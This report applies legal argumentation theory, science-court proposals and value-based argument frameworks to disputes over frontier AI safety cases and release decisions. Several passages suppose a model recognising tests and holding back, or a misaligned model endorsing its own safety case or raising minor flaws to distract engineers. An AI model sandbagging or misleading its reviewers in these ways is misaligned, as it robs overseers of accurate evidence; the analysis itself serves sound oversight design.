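Suppose a trade union, a parents' group and a network of scientists publish a statement with 40,000 signatures calling on a developer to withdraw a model. They have seen only what the developer published, and nobody is obliged to read their statement. Whether they deserve a reply depends largely on the statement's content.

If the statement only calls the release reckless, it does not challenge any particular step of the safety case. But if it points out that the developer tested the model without internet access and then released it with access, it contains a defeater, which the developer should answer even if only one of the 40,000 signatories understands it.

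The signatures matter more if the coalition disputes the objective. It might accept that the risk is within the developer's limit, but deny that a company may impose even that much risk to build a better chatbot. More testing of the model could not settle that disagreement. A nuclear licensing board would probably exclude the equivalent objection, because its task is to apply existing safety requirements. Excluding it is easier to justify when a public authority has set the acceptable level of risk than when the developer has chosen its own. If the developer chose the level, the people exposed to the risk have a strong claim to a reply.

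The coalition may also contain more than one party, for instance if more tests would satisfy the scientists but not the union. Under the nuclear rule, petitioners who sponsor a contention together must name one representative for it. A coalition could do the same for each objection, so that the developer would know whom to answer and the members would not be implying that they agree on everything.

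### The model as a reviewer of its own case

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by the model under assessment. The model cannot independently publish an objection or demand a reply, so it takes part only as far as the company allows.

The argument from competence gives Anthropic a reason to ask for such a review, because a capable model can check calculations, compare claims across a long document and suggest tests that people have overlooked. The argument from inside knowledge is weaker, because a model may not be able to report accurately on how it works. The argument from exposure applies only if the model has interests that the decision could harm, which is contested.

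A favourable review gives the company little evidence about misalignment. A well-behaved model might endorse the claim that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, but so might a misaligned model trying to avoid detection. If both are about equally likely to endorse it, the endorsement is almost worthless as evidence.

A model's specific criticisms can be more useful, because people can check them without trusting the model. If the model points out that two supposedly independent tests share a flaw, engineers can examine the tests. Engineers should still choose for themselves what else to examine, because a misaligned model could raise small problems to distract them from a large one.

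The rights of these challengers compare as follows:

| Challenger | Object | See the evidence | Receive a reply | Force a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petitioner with standing and an admissible contention in a US nuclear case | Yes | Public documents, and sometimes sensitive material on request | The applicant may answer | Yes, a ruling by the presiding officer |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, because DeepMind published its safety case | Published material only | No, though DeepMind could comment on a draft | No |
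| The dismissed OpenAI researchers | Disputed, as regards what they could tell METR | Some, through their work | Not established by either account | Not established by either account |
| The invented coalition | Yes, in public | Published material only | No guarantee, though a specific defeater deserves one | No |
| The model under assessment | Only if the developer allows it | Only what the developer provides | No | No |

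## How a neutral third party decides a dispute

The right to force a decision is of little use unless someone can make a decision that stands even if the parties still disagree. The two-party model has no such person. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Henry Prakken (2006) gives the example of Paul, who claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that it is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause. Paul accepts that they reported this but says that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul gives in, though the rules could not have forced him to. An adjudicator could end the dispute without Paul's agreement, so Paul and Olga would have to persuade the adjudicator instead of each other.

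Olga's reply about airbags is a rebutting counterargument, which supports the opposite conclusion. Paul's answer is an undercutting counterargument, in which the speaker accepts the reasons but denies that they support the conclusion. The objection that a model recognised it was being tested and held back is also undercutting.

### Prakken's model of adjudication

*A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) describes legal disputes as a game for three players. The plaintiff makes a claim, the defendant disputes it, and the adjudicator decides. In a safety dispute, the developer plays the plaintiff because it claims that the system is safe. The game begins with a pleadings phase, in which the plaintiff and defendant argue and the adjudicator mostly keeps order. Then comes a decision phase, in which only the adjudicator speaks.

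Nearly every move replies to one earlier move, and a reply either attacks that move or surrenders to it. The players can make these moves, where p stands for any statement:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why p; rule the move illegal | Concede p |
| Ask why p | Argue for p; ask why not p; give the questioner the burden of showing that p is false; rule the move illegal | Retract p |
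| Argue for p | Ask why a premise is true; make a counterargument; rule the move illegal | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract p | Rule the move illegal | None |
| Assign a burden, rule a move illegal, pass, or terminate | None | None |

An "illegal" move is one that breaks the rules of the particular court, such as a deadline for evidence.

At any point, each move is either "in" or "out". A move is out if at least one attack on it is in. It is in if all the attacks on it are out, or if the other side has surrendered to it. A move without replies is therefore in, and a party can rescue a move by defeating the attacks on it. Conceding one premise of an argument does not save the argument while another premise is in dispute. The plaintiff is winning whenever the opening claim is in; otherwise the defendant is.

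The plaintiff starts. Each adversary can make several moves in a turn, replying to any earlier move by the other side, and ends the turn by passing. The adjudicator then checks whether those moves were legal, assigns a burden if necessary, and either ends the pleadings or passes. If the pleadings continue, whoever is losing takes the next turn.

The model uses two burdens of proof. The burden of production determines who must offer an argument when a statement is disputed, and by default it falls on whoever made the statement. The burden of persuasion determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is evenly balanced. The adjudicator can assign the burden of production during the pleadings, and settles the burden of persuasion before the decision phase starts.

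Seven rules, which Prakken numbers R8 to R14, set out the adjudicator's powers:

- **R8:** Only the adjudicator can assign a burden, rule a move illegal or terminate a phase. The adjudicator cannot argue during the pleadings, and can only argue or terminate in the decision phase.
- **R9:** During the pleadings, the adjudicator's rulings must reply to moves from the turn that has just ended, except where R10 applies.
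- **R10:** If one adversary asks "why p?" and the other responds "why not p?", the adjudicator must decide who has the burden, unless the response was illegal.
- **R11:** The burden falls on the adversary whose question the adjudicator attacks.
- **R12:** Nobody can reply any further to a move that the adjudicator has ruled illegal or answered with a burden.
- **R13:** The adversaries cannot speak after the adjudicator terminates the pleadings, and nobody can speak after the adjudicator terminates the decision phase.
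- **R14:** If the adversary who is winning can no longer start losing, the adjudicator can only terminate.

The plaintiff wins the dispute if the opening claim is in at the end of the decision phase.

### A safety dispute, move by move

The virology model discussed earlier scored 30 per cent, below the threshold of 50. Suppose the developer claims that the model cannot give a novice serious help in growing a dangerous virus, and the evaluator doubts that the testing revealed everything the model can do. The table shows the status of every move, excluding passes, at three points.

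| Move | What the player does | End of pleadings | After move 13 | After move 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | Claims that the model lacks the ability | Out | In | Out |
| 2. Evaluator, to 1 | Asks why | In | Out | In |
| 3. Developer, to 2 | Argues that it scored 30 per cent, that the testing drew out its full ability, and that a model scoring below 50 per cent under such testing lacks the ability | Out | In | Out |
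| 4. Evaluator, to 3 | Concedes the score | In | In | In |
| 5. Evaluator, to 3 | Asks why the testing drew out its full ability | In | Out | In |
| 6. Developer, to 5 | Asks why it did not | Out | Out | Out |
| 7. Adjudicator, to 6 | Gives the developer the burden of showing that it did | In | In | In |
| 8. Developer, to 5 | Argues that specialists improved the prompts for two weeks, until the score stopped rising | Out | In | Out |
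| 9. Evaluator, to 8 | Argues that the testing fell short, because the model solved 11 of 20 problems when it had a web search tool | In | Out | Out |
| 10. Evaluator, to 8 | Argues from newly found transcripts that the model was holding back | Out | Out | Out |
| 11. Adjudicator, to 10 | Rules the transcripts illegal because they arrived after the deadline | In | In | In |
| 12. Adjudicator | Terminates the pleadings | – | – | – |
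| 13. Adjudicator, to 9 | Argues that move 8 outweighs move 9, because 20 problems are too few | – | In | In |
| 14. Adjudicator, to 8 | Argues that move 8 does not support its conclusion, because the specialists gave the model no tools | – | – | In |

The status of the developer's claim changes several times during the pleadings. The claim stands until the evaluator asks for a reason, and stands again when the developer supplies one at move 3. Move 5 defeats it by attacking a premise. The developer restores it at move 6 by demanding that the evaluator prove the testing inadequate, but it falls again when the adjudicator rejects that demand. The argument about prompts restores the claim, and the evaluator's trial with the search tool then defeats it.

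Move 13 is a priority argument, which breaks a tie between conflicting arguments by ranking one as stronger. If the adjudicator stopped there, the developer would win. Move 14, an undercutting argument, removes the developer's support for saying that the testing was thorough, though it does not show that the model could help a novice. The adjudicator then ends the decision phase, and the developer loses.

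Suppose instead that the adjudicator considered moves 8 and 9 equally strong and had no objection of their own. If the developer had the burden of persuasion, the developer would lose without the adjudicator having to say anything. If the evaluator had the burden of proving that the testing fell short, the rules would let the developer win by repeating move 8 in reply to move 9. The same evidence would produce opposite rulings, depending on who had the burden.

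### Where the model fits public safety badly

Prakken designed the model around a fairly typical civil procedure, in which two people argue over something that belongs to one of them. People outside the dispute have more to lose from a mistaken safety ruling than from a mistaken ruling in a case like that.

Under R12, nobody can dispute a ruling on the burden of production or on whether evidence is admissible. Such a ruling can decide the case, as Prakken's example shows. A plaintiff sues for €500 under a sales contract, and the defendant produces a court document declaring that he was insane when he signed. The plaintiff has a laboratory report that the document is forged, but the judge excludes the report because it arrives late. The plaintiff loses, although by Prakken's analysis the arguments would have favoured him if the report had counted. In the virology dispute, the adjudicator excludes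 transcripts that might show the model holding back. If the ruling had ended at move 13, the developer would have won even though the adjudicator had evidence of danger.

Prakken defends R12 by arguing that such rulings have to settle the issue. An appeal is possible, but it starts a new dialogue. He suggests letting the adversaries argue about admissibility and burdens before the adjudicator rules, which would catch some mistakes without making every ruling provisional. A safety procedure could go further. If the evaluator missed a deadline, it might lose the right to rely on the transcripts in the hearing, but the adjudicator would still have to pass them to whoever controls the release, because the public should not suffer for the evaluator's lateness.

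Appeals can correct a ruling on the burden of proof, but they take time. *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007) applies the model to a 1970s Dutch lawsuit over a camping tent. Nieborg said he had bought the tent from an acquaintance, van der Velde, and paid for it with work. Van der Velde, who said he had only lent it, took it back by force and sold it to van der Weg, whom Nieborg sued. The district court told Nieborg to prove that he had owned the tent, and the court of appeal agreed. The High Court reversed this because the law presumed that Nieborg, having held the tent, owned it. Nieborg now had to prove only that he had lost it against his will, while van der Weg had to prove the loan. Both succeeded, so van der Weg won. The case went through three courts, and an AI model already on public release might cause harm before even the first appeal.

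R14 causes a different problem because it requires the adjudicator to end the dispute once the defendant concedes the main claim or the plaintiff retracts it. This is reasonable in a dispute over €500, since a defendant may choose to pay. But suppose the evaluator is friendly with the developer, or hopes for more work from it, and concedes at move 2 that the model lacks the ability. An adjudicator who thinks the testing was poor still cannot ask about tools or prompts. The evaluator has conceded on behalf of everyone the model might endanger, though none of them chose the evaluator to represent them.

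An evaluator who said nothing would protect the public better than one who conceded the main claim. Once the developer has given an argument, the adjudicator can reject a premise that nobody disputed by attacking it in the decision phase, but it loses this power if the evaluator concedes the main claim. One remedy within the model is for the adjudicator to use its power to rule a concession illegal. The rules of procedure could forbid an evaluator to concede a safety claim, or require it to explain the concession and let others object first. A simpler remedy is to drop R14 for claims that affect third parties.

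The model also has only two adversaries. Prakken's 2006 review defines the proponents and opponents of a claim as groups, so several people could easily share a side. It is harder to accommodate the government institute and the independent researcher, who both dispute the developer's claim but disagree about releasing the AI model to vetted laboratories. Ruling that the claim is out would not settle which of their proposals to adopt. The adjudicator could hear a separate claim for each proposal, but would then have to keep the answers consistent. Even on the single question of ability, the procedure would need a rule for whose concession counts. If the institute accepts the developer's new test and the researcher does not, the dispute should continue.

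### Adversarial and inquisitorial decisions

In an adversarial procedure, the parties determine what is in dispute and supply the evidence, while in an inquisitorial procedure the decision-maker also investigates. The procedure in the tent case was close to adversarial. As Prakken explains, Dutch civil judges had to accept claims that neither side disputed and could rely only on generally known facts and those the parties had put forward, though they supplied the law themselves.

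An inquisitorial regulator could reject an uncontested claim. If the developer and the evaluator agreed that the testing drew out the model's full ability, the regulator could still ask for the prompts, order a test with tools and reject the claim if the score rose. The US nuclear regulator similarly must assess safety even without a hearing. Prakken's 2008 adjudicator has only some of these powers. They can reject undisputed premises and raise new counterarguments in the decision phase, but they cannot question the parties during the pleadings or order a test. Making this adjudicator an inquisitorial regulator would mean adding the two missing powers and removing R14.

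In an adversarial procedure, each side has a motive to look for weaknesses that the other would rather hide, and an adjudicator who has built neither case may find it easier to be fair. A regulator that has spent three months developing an objection may be reluctant to rule against it. A regulator that investigates also needs staff, computing power and access to the model, and without them it may end up relying on the developer anyway.

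These advantages depend on a capable opponent who wants to win. Where an evaluator is friendly, underfunded or absent, the case for an inquisitorial procedure is much stronger. A public body can get some of the benefits of both by having one team investigate and argue against the developer while another team rules. The investigating team could not settle for private reasons, and the ruling team would not have to judge its own work.

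### The judge as a stand-in for reasonable parties

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, is another way to explain what a judge adds. It describes how two reasonable people would resolve a disagreement. They identify what they disagree about, agree on rules and starting points, argue, and establish who has successfully defended their position. The theory assumes that both want a rational resolution and are free to say what they think.

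People in court often have aims other than resolving their dispute reasonably. A defendant may be there unwillingly and try to delay the case. According to Feteris, the judge therefore does alone what reasonable parties would do together. The judge sets time limits, assigns the burden of proof, and decides which facts need proving and whether the claim has enough support. The parties would probably never agree on rules, so the legal code sets them in advance.

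Feteris also gives the judge the role of a supplementary opponent. Even if the defendant does not appear, the judge checks whether the facts the plaintiff states would justify the claim under the law. An AI safety adjudicator could similarly ask whether a low test score, if accurate, would show that the model lacks the ability being tested. The adjudicator could then notice that the model might have held back, even if no challenger had thought of it. Unlike a judge who has to accept undisputed facts, a safety adjudicator should also check the facts, for instance by finding out whether the developer ran the tests as it described.

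A substitute for the legal code is harder to find. In an ordinary discussion, Feteris explains, a premise is acceptable if the participants accept it. In court it has to meet an external legal standard, which makes decisions more predictable and helps judges treat like cases alike. No comparable standard specifies how much effort must go into drawing out a model's abilities. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* thought the gaps they found reflected the state of the field and were not peculiar to DeepMind. An adjudicator who demanded much more than current practice might therefore reject nearly every safety case, while one who accepted current practice might approve cases with the same gaps. Publishing the standard before a dispute begins would be fairer, because developers would know what they have to show and challengers would know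 what they can demand.

Feteris requires the judge to give reasons, so that the parties understand the decision and a higher court can check it. This improves on Prakken's 2008 model, in which the adjudicator assigns burdens without explanation. But a judge can give reasons and still leave objections unanswered. In the tent case, the judge relied on three witnesses who supported the loan. Nieborg's lawyer had attacked the honesty of all three and argued that one of them, Gjaltema, was in no position to know about the loan. The judge defended the testimony of another witness, van der Velde, partly because the other two supported it, but did not respond to the attacks on those two. When Prakken worked out the status of every move, Nieborg's claim still stood, although the judge had ruled against him.

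That does not prove that Nieborg should have won. Dutch law did not require the judge to answer every argument about the evidence, and Prakken had to interpret many incomplete statements to fit them into the model. He concludes that models like his are better suited to analysing disputes than to regulating them. Before publishing a ruling, a safety adjudicator could use such a model to list every defeater, record any answer to it and check whether any unanswered defeater would reverse the result.

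### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a new institution, which journalists called the science court, to judge scientific disputes that matter to public policy. Experts on opposing sides would argue before a panel of scientists who could follow the evidence but had not taken a side. The court would report what was known and leave the decision to others. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, says it would not even recommend a course of action. In this report's terms, it would be an adjudicator of the facts and a reviewer of the policy.

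The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had made a similar proposal, recounts in *The Science Court* (1993) that he helped Kantrowitz draft a plan for a presidential task force in 1976. Some 250 people attended a meeting about it, and leaders of the main American scientific societies endorsed an experiment. But after Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the new administration had other priorities, and the full experiment never took place.

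Mazur and Kantrowitz ran smaller trials at universities. Mazur refereed one about whether electromagnetic fields from high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The leading experts on the two sides had been in the controversy for three years and had testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Two scientists who believed in the hazard wrote a list of factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, but found the list much better after the two scientists revised it. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual questions could be treated separately.

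In these trials, the experts disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected, and nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements with the available data. Mazur therefore came to think the court did not need judges. A referee could help the experts list the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed, and policymakers could work from those lists.

This would be useful in a dispute over a safety case. The developer and the evaluator might agree on the score, the prompts and the lack of tools, and disagree only about how much tools would have helped. But somebody would still have to decide what to do about that uncertainty. If the developer has the burden of persuasion, a finding that nobody knows means the developer has not established its claim, whereas the same finding favours release if the challenger has the burden. Mazur's lists therefore can't settle such a dispute without a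 rule about who has the burden.

The trials also suggest that a voluntary court would struggle to attract both sides. In every case, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the side winning it had to be pushed. A developer that is already free to release its model has little to gain from a hearing it might lose. It would have more reason to attend if release depended on the result.

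### Whether facts and values separate

The main objection to the science court is that its judges could not keep values out of their findings. In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993), the philosopher Carl Cranor makes this argument about chemicals that may cause cancer. Scientists must decide how to weigh positive studies against negative ones, which level of statistical significance to require, and what tumours in animals imply about people. These choices affect whether they are more likely to condemn a harmless chemical (a false positive), which wastes money and may ruin a business, or to clear a harmful one (a false negative), which leaves people exposed to it.

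Researchers usually worry more about false positives, because they do not want to add errors to scientific knowledge, while public health officials often worry more about false negatives. Cranor thinks a science court would probably adopt the researchers' standards and report that there was too little evidence to call a chemical a human carcinogen. The public might take this to mean that the chemical was safe. Where the law keeps a chemical on the market until somebody proves it dangerous, the court would then have unintentionally helped one side of the political argument.

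Cranor compares the usual 5 per cent significance test to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much stricter than the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases. The comparison is loose, since a significance level is not the probability that a claim is false. But he is still right that a panel that demands very strong evidence before recognising a danger has chosen to tolerate missing more dangers.

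The problem is particularly clear with inability claims. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, observes that it is inherently hard to show that an effect is absent. His example is a dispute over whether drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. A panel reviewing the virology model could correctly answer no to two questions on the same evidence: whether anyone has shown that the model can help a novice, and whether the developer has shown that it cannot. A newspaper could report the first answer as good news for the developer and the second as bad news.

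Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replies that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He accepts that the decision to try is itself a value judgement. He makes it because people who control both the facts and the decision will be tempted to bend the facts to suit the decision, especially when their audience cannot check them. He also wants panels to state clearly what science does not know, so that a political compromise does not hide it.

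Mazur adds that separating facts from values was easy in practice. Participants could ask whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill without first agreeing on what to do for the residents or about the chemical industry. He concedes that all discussion involves values, but thinks that shared values do no harm and that a court only needs to remove the blatant ones that make rival camps report different facts.

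Mazur's trials are good evidence that experts can write down factual questions without arguing about policy. They are weaker evidence against Cranor, whose objection concerns how much evidence the judges should require before answering. The power-line trial ended before any judge had to answer. Mazur also found that the remaining questions could not be answered with existing data, which helps Cranor's case because the standard of proof matters most for those questions.

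A panel could avoid some of the difficulty by describing the strength of the evidence without giving a verdict. Cranor doubts that this would help the public much, because a report free of all policy judgements might make sense only to experts. He would prefer an open debate about the data, the standard of evidence and the policy together. He also worries about delay, because a slow court leaves people exposed to chemicals already in use. With a frontier model, the effect of delay depends on whether release waits for the ruling. If it does, delay mostly harms the developer and anyone who would have benefited from the model.

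For the virology model, a panel could establish whether the specialists used tools, how the score changed and how often the model mentioned being tested. Whether this is enough testing depends partly on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one. A public authority could set that standard before the hearing and decide who loses if the evidence falls short. The panel would still need judgement to apply the standard, but challengers could see which part of the ruling came from the scientists and which came from the authority.

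## Acceptance that depends on the audience's values

Two adjudicators can agree on every fact about an AI model and still rule differently on its release, because one cares more about preventing harm and the other about the people the model would help. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who studies legal argument, devised a method for working out which arguments are acceptable to people with different priorities. His method extends a simpler framework that leaves values out.

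### Arguments and attacks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) takes its guiding idea from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. It reduces a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, ignoring their content.

In his example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify his side's refusal. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, because his last argument is unanswered and defeats the only attack on his opening one.

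Dung makes this exact with four definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set contains an attack on everything that attacks the argument.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if every argument in it is acceptable with respect to the set.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.

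A preferred extension is a position that someone could defend against every attack on the list. Some disputes have more than one. For example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself, and Dung's theory gives no reason to choose between them.

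In this literature, accepting an argument only means including it in such a position, whereas accepting a safety case means acting on it.

### Adding values

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) argues that Dung's model suits questions of fact better than questions about what to do. For example, some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both groups may believe each other's predictions and think both goals are good, but disagree because they rank the goals differently.

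In Bench-Capon's framework, every argument promotes one value, and an audience is a group defined by how it ranks those values. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so an attack between arguments that promote the same value always succeeds. To find what an audience should accept, an analyst deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and applies Dung's definitions to the rest. If no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension.

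An argument is objectively acceptable if every possible audience accepts it, subjectively acceptable if at least one does, and indefensible if none does. "Objectively" means that the argument is acceptable under every ranking of the values, given this particular set of arguments, not that it is true.

### Three arguments about a release

Suppose a government institute advises against releasing a model, on the strength of tests it will not publish. There are three arguments:

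- **A:** The developer should release the model, because it would help users. This promotes benefit.
- **B attacks A:** The developer should withhold the model, because nobody has ruled out severe harm. This promotes safety.
- **C attacks B:** B rests on evidence that no outsider can inspect. This promotes openness.

In Dung's model, C stands because nothing attacks it. C defeats B, which leaves A without a surviving attacker, so everyone should accept A and C. Once values come in, C defeats B only for audiences that do not rank safety above openness. B then defeats A only if B has survived and the audience does not rank benefit above safety. Three values have six strict rankings:

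| Ranking | Does C defeat B? | Does B defeat A? | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit > safety > openness | No | No, because benefit outranks safety | A, B, C |
| Benefit > openness > safety | Yes | No | A, C |
| Safety > benefit > openness | No | Yes | B, C |
| Safety > openness > benefit | No | Yes | B, C |
| Openness > benefit > safety | Yes | No | A, C |
| Openness > safety > benefit | Yes | No, because C has already defeated B | A, C |

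All six audiences accept C, so it is objectively acceptable. Four accept A, which fails only when safety comes first, and the three that rank safety above openness accept B. A and B are therefore only subjectively acceptable. The four-to-three count does not show that most people favor release, since nearly everyone might belong to one of the audiences that put safety first. Combining different audiences' verdicts is a separate problem.

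Oddly, the audience in the last row cares least about benefit yet accepts the release, because the only argument against release relied on secret evidence. A person with those priorities would more likely want to see the tests before the model's release. This demand is a fourth argument, D, which promotes openness and attacks A. D defeats A unless benefit outranks openness. With D included, A survives only for the two audiences that put benefit first.

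So the result depends heavily on whether somebody thought of D. Bench-Capon assumes that the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which ones attack which others, but parties to a dispute over a safety case may well disagree about both. The framework also lets an argument for release stand until another argument attacks it, whereas the safety case method treats a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An analyst who wants that presumption has to add it as an argument.

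### Accepting an argument and its attacker

The audience in the first row accepts both A and B, although A is a reason to release the model and B is a reason to withhold it. Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, consider such results a serious fault, because an extension is supposed to be a coherent point of view.

Amgoud and Vesic show how deleting attacks can lead to contradiction. An everyday version of their example might use three statements: the model had web access during a test, web access always leaves a trace in the log, and the log contains no trace. The second and third imply that the model had no web access, which attacks the first. But if the first statement is the most certain, the analyst deletes this attack and ends up accepting both that the model had web access and that it did not. Amgoud and Vesic would instead keep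 every attack and use preferences to compare whole sets of arguments, so that no accepted set contains both an argument and its attacker.

This example does not damage Bench-Capon's framework much, because he gives all factual arguments the same value, and attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed. The objection still applies to A and B. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply in *Value-based Argumentation* that an argument can be undefeated but ineffective. The audience in the first row cannot answer B and has to acknowledge it, but does not act on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon complain that Amgoud and Vesic's approach treats an outweighed argument as refuted.

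In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's road safety example, a government can reduce deaths by installing speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or by educating drivers, which costs money. If it ranks its budget above life and life above privacy, it installs the cameras. The privacy argument is still undefeated, but it doesn't stop the cameras because life ranks above privacy. If money becomes available, so that the government can rank life above its budget, both policies are defensible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then choose education, because it saves lives without overriding the privacy argument.

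Similarly, an audience that accepts both A and B has a reason to look for a form of release to which B is a weaker objection, such as one limited to vetted laboratories. It would have no such reason if it thought B had been refuted. For decisions about what to do, Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore have the stronger argument.

### Why truth outranks every value

Bench-Capon illustrates the role of facts with a well-known moral puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, so he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers to save his life. A critic objects that Hal endangered Carla's life. Hal's defender replies that Carla has plenty of insulin.

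Bench-Capon treats fact, which he and Atkinson later call truth, as a value that every audience must rank first. Otherwise, a critic who ranked life first could ignore a factual reply. Ranking another value above fact, he writes, would be "wishful thinking". Atkinson and Bench-Capon, drawing on the philosopher John Searle, explain that beliefs have to fit the one world that exists, while actions aim to make the world fit people's desires, and reasonable people can want different futures.

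Under this rule, an audience's preferences cannot override evidence. Suppose A rests on the claim that the model helps doctors diagnose patients, and a sound trial finds that it does not. That finding defeats A for all six audiences, including those that put benefit first. Likewise, if sound tests ruled out severe harm, an audience that put safety first would have to give up B.

The rule does not determine which factual claims are true. Suppose the developer argues that its tests rule out severe harm, and an evaluator argues that they do not, because the model recognised the tests and held back. These arguments attack each other and both have truth as their value, so no ranking of values can decide between them. Leaving D aside, if the developer is right, all six audiences accept A and none accepts B. If the evaluator is right, four audiences accept A and three accept B, as before.

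When a fact is uncertain, Bench-Capon lets the person who needs persuading assume whichever answer suits them. So a developer cannot claim to have persuaded a critic who puts safety first while the evaluator's objection is unresolved. This fits a safety case, where the developer bears the burden of proof. But it would also let a critic reject the case over the slightest doubt, so someone still has to judge when the evidence has settled a question.

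### How hard it is to check every audience

Three values can be ranked in six ways, five in 120, and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) examines how much work it takes to classify an argument.

The number of steps needed to check whether a single audience would accept an argument grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks, as long as no loop of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value. Finding out whether any audience would accept it is much harder. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that this problem, called subjective acceptance, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed ranking of values, but a method that always finds a suitable one quickly is unlikely to exist. Objective acceptance, which requires every audience to accept the argument, is co-NP-complete. A computer can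 quickly confirm that the argument fails under a given ranking, but there is unlikely to be a fast general method for establishing that no such ranking exists.

The proof for subjective acceptance starts with a standard hard problem, which is to find true-or-false settings that satisfy a long list of conditions, and translates it into a value-based framework. Each setting becomes a choice about which of two values ranks higher. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a target argument, and the attacking argument drops out only if the ranking satisfies that condition. Some audience accepts the target exactly when the original problem has a solution. Dunne reports in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that no efficient method has been found for either kind of acceptance, even under severe limits on how the arguments connect.

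Dunne and Bench-Capon also define a critical pair for an argument as two values such that some audience ranking them in one order accepts the argument, but no audience ranking them in the reverse order does. Safety and openness are a critical pair for B, which is never accepted when openness ranks higher. A has no critical pair in the original example, because it can be accepted either when benefit ranks high or when C defeats B. Finding critical pairs is even harder in general, but it would show negotiators which disagreement they need to resolve.

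These results matter less in practice because, as Dunne and Bench-Capon point out, a particular dispute involves few audiences, even if the values are many. If six parties are arguing about a safety case, an analyst can check their six rankings and ignore the millions of other possible ones. Learning what those rankings are may be harder, but they can be partly inferred from the arguments each party accepts. Anyone who accepts two arguments, one of which attacks the other, must rank the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacker. A reviewer who grants B and still recommends release has therefore put benefit above safety, whether or not they say so.

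### Arguing about the ranking itself

Bench-Capon's original framework takes each ranking as given. Sanjay Modgil, another computer scientist, objects that people also argue about their preferences. His *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's theory to include such arguments. In the extended theory, an argument that one consideration outweighs another attacks the attack between them, rather than either consideration itself.

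Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, give the example of two weather forecasts. The BBC predicts sunshine in London and CNN predicts rain, so each forecast attacks the other. One speaker says the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels CNN's attack. A second speaker replies that CNN has the better statistical record, which cancels the BBC's attack, and adds that statistics are a sounder basis for comparison than instinct. The statistical comparison therefore wins, and the forecast of rain is accepted.

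In the release dispute, someone might argue that safety should outrank benefit because deaths are irreversible, while a delayed benefit still arrives. A doctor might answer that the benefit arrives too late for patients who die in the meantime. Modgil's extension can represent both of these arguments, whereas the original framework can represent only the different rankings they support.

Modgil and Bench-Capon arrange such disputes in three levels, with ordinary arguments at the bottom, preferences between values in the middle and whole audiences at the top. They also show how to translate the result back into a Dung framework by adding arguments such as "A defeats B". But people can also argue about which audience to prefer. Representing that dispute takes a fourth level, and the logic allows a fifth. In a real decision somebody has to stop at some level, and the formal model cannot settle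 whose ranking should then govern, because that is a question about legitimacy.

### Whether the model excuses bias

Under Bench-Capon's framework, a developer that expects to earn billions from a release could announce that it ranks benefit first, then release the model without answering B. A critic might complain that the framework lets developers present self-interest as a respectable value ranking. Dunne and Bench-Capon acknowledge that what persuades an audience may depend on its prejudices, and their definitions treat a prejudiced ranking the same as a considered one.

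The framework still requires an audience to use the same ranking of values for every argument. If the developer dismisses the institute's warning because the tests are secret, it ranks openness above safety. It then cannot refuse to publish its own virology tests on the grounds that they might help criminals, because that would require the opposite ranking.

The developer might answer that the two situations differ. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues) describes a method for automated agents whose priorities change with the context, such as a garden sprinkler that balances plant health against saving water differently depending on the weather. The designer must write down the conditions that trigger each change. A developer could reasonably do the same, but its exceptions would be more credible if it stated them before knowing which decisions they would favour.

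Ranking truth first prevents a cruder kind of bias, but only if people label arguments correctly. The objection that a model recognised a test is factual, but if the developer labels it "caution", an audience that ranks benefit first can dismiss it without looking at the transcripts. A reviewer should therefore check the labels before the ranking.

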